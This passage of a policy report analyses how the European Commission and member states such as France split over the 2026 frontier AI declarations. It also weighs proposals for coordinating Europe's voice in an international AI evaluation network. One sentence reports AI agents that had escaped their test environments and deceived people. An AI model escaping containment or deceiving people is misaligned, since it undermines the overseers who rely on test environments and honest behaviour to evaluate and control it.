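| FAO | Union and member states take turns | Includes binding treaties | Low at present |
| Codex Alimentarius | Union and member states take turns | Voluntary, with weight in trade law | High in subject, low in procedure |
| Basel Committee | ECB and authorities from eight member states | Non-binding until legislators adopt them | High in its mix of central and national bodies |
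| International Competition Network | Commission and national authorities | Non-binding recommendations | High in working methods, lower in members' powers |

The precedents give little support to a single European seat. Where Europeans speak separately, they rely on an agreement about who decides or on regular contact at home. The AI declarations of autumn 2026 showed the problems that arise when they have neither.

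### The September call: the Commission signs, France does not

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call for tighter control of the most capable AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it together with the Commission. The signatories included Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the prime ministers of Spain and the Netherlands. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) instead counts 22 countries, with Finland and Norway leading the initiative and 20 others joining them.

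The signatories want companies to be required to test models before release, and they want companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional bodies to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds.

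France did not sign, and neither did the United States, China, the United Kingdom or Japan. Von der Leyen's signature is legally compatible with France's absence, because the Commission represents the Union, not the French government. It is less certain whether the Commission could take this position without the Council. Proposing a new UN body is much closer to making policy than jointly testing an AI model is, so the Court's ruling on the Swiss memorandum is a more obvious obstacle here.

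The result was politically awkward because a government that asked whether Europe wanted mandatory testing and an international oversight body would have heard yes from the Commission and Germany, but could not have assumed that France agreed.

### The Paris Call: France signs, the EU does not

Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that about 50 people joined the discussions by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States didn't sign.

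The EU did not sign the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning, the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the Union or the Commission. The Canadian notice describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so the Union could still join.

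| | September call | Paris Call, list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | yes | no |
| France | no | yes |
| Germany, Spain | yes | no |
| Finland, Netherlands | yes | yes |
| Canada, Norway | yes | yes |
| Japan, United Kingdom | no | yes |
| United States | no | no |

The copies also differ slightly in wording. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add "verification". Macron's office and its partners were evidently still editing the text, or circulating more than one version, on the day of the signing.

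Both declarations call for outside evaluation, common standards and better sharing of incident reports, and the Paris declaration cites the September call as part of the groundwork. They differ mainly in how much they ask of companies. The September signatories want mandatory testing before release. In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Paris signatories also proposed no new oversight body and agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

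This did not lower the standard within the EU, because the AI Act already requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and no declaration can release them from that duty. France, Finland and the Netherlands promised less in Paris than EU law requires.

The Paris Call's reference to "competent national authorities" fits poorly with EU law, under which the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Signatories commit to compliance with safety standards that these authorities establish or recognise, under the authorities' oversight. France could avoid a conflict by reading the phrase as whichever authority is competent under the applicable law. If it instead treated the declaration as grounds for supervising model providers itself, it would conflict with the Commission's exclusive power.

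The most important promises for the Network concern evaluation. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. They also recognised the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare.

Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, four of the Network's ten members, had signed by 10 November. If these four designed the reporting format together and then offered it to the Network, the AI Office would receive a nearly finished proposal co-written by France. If the format left out information that the AI Office needs for enforcement, such as how testers tried to get around a model's safeguards, the Commission would have to reopen the discussion in front of the other members. France and the Commission could prevent this with a short conversation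 beforehand.

The Commission and France share responsibility for the split. The Commission joined a declaration without France in September, and France led one without the Commission in November. Other member states also pursue their own AI diplomacy. In July the Dutch government presented its *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) to parliament, although the Netherlands has no seat in the Network. The Netherlands and Finland then signed both declarations, supporting the Commission's position while also joining the French initiative.

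### What European officials propose

The Commission wants a leading role in talks on global rules. In September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI developers to discuss how to support efforts to "pace the frontier". She also called for international collaboration on testing and evaluating frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has been pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk.

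Virkkunen seems content to have several organisations involved in testing. At a conference in the autumn, she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report. The context was AI agents that had escaped their test environments and deceived people. Her call does not settle who should speak in the Network, but it suggests that she does not want the AI Office to replace national institutes.

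Hungary would go much further towards a single European team. In October its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The experts would join companies' work during development and testing to assess the risks, and could slow or stop development of a dangerous model if necessary. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, defended the idea at a meeting of ministers in Brussels on 1 December. Tanács argued that voluntary promises from companies are not enough, and that European countries could act much more effectively together than separately.

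FAST would be both an evaluator and an enforcer. The Commission can already have a model taken off the market, but a power to stop a company from training one goes beyond that, so Hungary's plan would probably need new legislation. It would also need a company's cooperation or some legal authority over its operations, since many of the most capable models come from laboratories outside the Union.

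A strong EU team inside the laboratories could reduce national institutes' access, because a company that already had European experts in its offices might refuse a separate visit from INESIA or DE-AISI. The institutes could respond by lending staff to FAST, but confidentiality would then limit what those staff could tell their own governments. Tanács is right that 27 separate teams would be wasteful, but one may not be enough, because it would have nobody to check its results.

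### What experts propose

Expert advice published in 2026 mostly calls for more European capacity, without requiring a single institute. In a joint statement of 16 November, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls for this alongside continuous monitoring, incident reporting and international cooperation. Europe could build that capacity in Brussels, in national institutes or in both. The planned EU evaluation capacity would combine the two, since it is meant to draw on expertise in the member states.

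*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) argues that Europe needs guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems. It concentrates on securing access to foreign systems because developing such systems in Europe would be extremely expensive. The strategy sets objectives for both the Union and its member states. A group of experts wrote it in a personal capacity between May and September, without funding from any government, company or EU institution.

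Speaking with one voice would help Europe negotiate access with AI developers. An American developer has more reason to agree to a single request made on behalf of a market of 27 countries than to separate requests from each capital. But this advantage comes from bargaining power over companies, so it does not apply to comparing test methods with Singapore.

In the open letter from the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the signatories also ask the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. If governments took up that idea, the Union would have to decide whether to seek one seat, several, or a system of taking turns. It would be wise to decide before the founding text was finished, because in the FAO, other countries had to amend the constitution before the Community could join.

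### Could the AI Board coordinate the two delegations?

The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, can set the general direction. Its members held their first strategic discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November, four days after the Paris Call. Xinhua's *Les dirigeants de l'UE réunis à Dublin pour discuter d'IA* (2026) describes an agenda that concentrated on competitiveness, dependence on foreign technology and Europe's own AI capabilities, with safety among the other subjects. Leaders will not settle technical details such as how many attempts a hacking test should allow, so day-to-day coordination has to happen elsewhere.

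The AI Board, on which every member state sits, is the obvious body to discuss the Network's agenda, and it would not need a new law to do so. Article 66 of the AI Act already tasks it with advising the Commission on international AI matters and contributing to cooperation with international organisations. The Board can also create subgroups for particular subjects.

The Board is becoming somewhat more stable. At its tenth meeting, chaired by the Irish presidency of the Council on 18 November, it endorsed rules under which an elected chair will serve for two years. According to Uuk, the members discussed industrial AI, self-driving vehicles, market surveillance and other implementation matters, and one of the experts behind the transformative AI strategy gave an overview of it. Uuk mentions no discussion of the Network. The next meeting is due in early March 2027.

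The Board meets only every few months, which is too slow to deal with an urgent finding. Many of its members also come from ministries or regulators and may never have run a model evaluation. The Board could set the rules for coordination, but a small subgroup with people from the AI Office, INESIA and DE-AISI would have to do most of the work. Countries without an institute should be able to see the subgroup's papers, since they would also be affected by any European position it produced.

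The subgroup could borrow its working rules from the other forums. Before a Network meeting, it would separate the agenda items that concern only methods from those that might affect what the AI Act requires of providers. Every delegation could give its own view on methods. On the other items, the Commission would state the Union's position, after the Council had approved it where EU law requires that. If France or Germany planned to publish a result about a named model, its institute would warn the AI Office a few days in advance, without sending confidential data that the company had not agreed to share.

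Suppose the Network circulates a draft that recommends ten attempts for each hacking task and proposes treating a model as dangerous if it completes half of the tasks. INESIA and the AI Office could openly disagree about the number of attempts, but France would put its case on the danger threshold to the subgroup first. If the Europeans could not agree in time, they would tell the other members that the Union had no position yet. France could still explain the security evidence behind its view, as long as it did not present that view as Europe's or press the Network to adopt a threshold that the AI Office was about to use.

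Such an arrangement would stop the French and Commission delegations from first learning of each other's position in a meeting with eight other governments. It would not prevent every public disagreement. A French minister could still sign another declaration without the Commission, and the Commission could do the same without France. Coordination between testers also cannot resolve a political dispute about whether testing should be mandatory.
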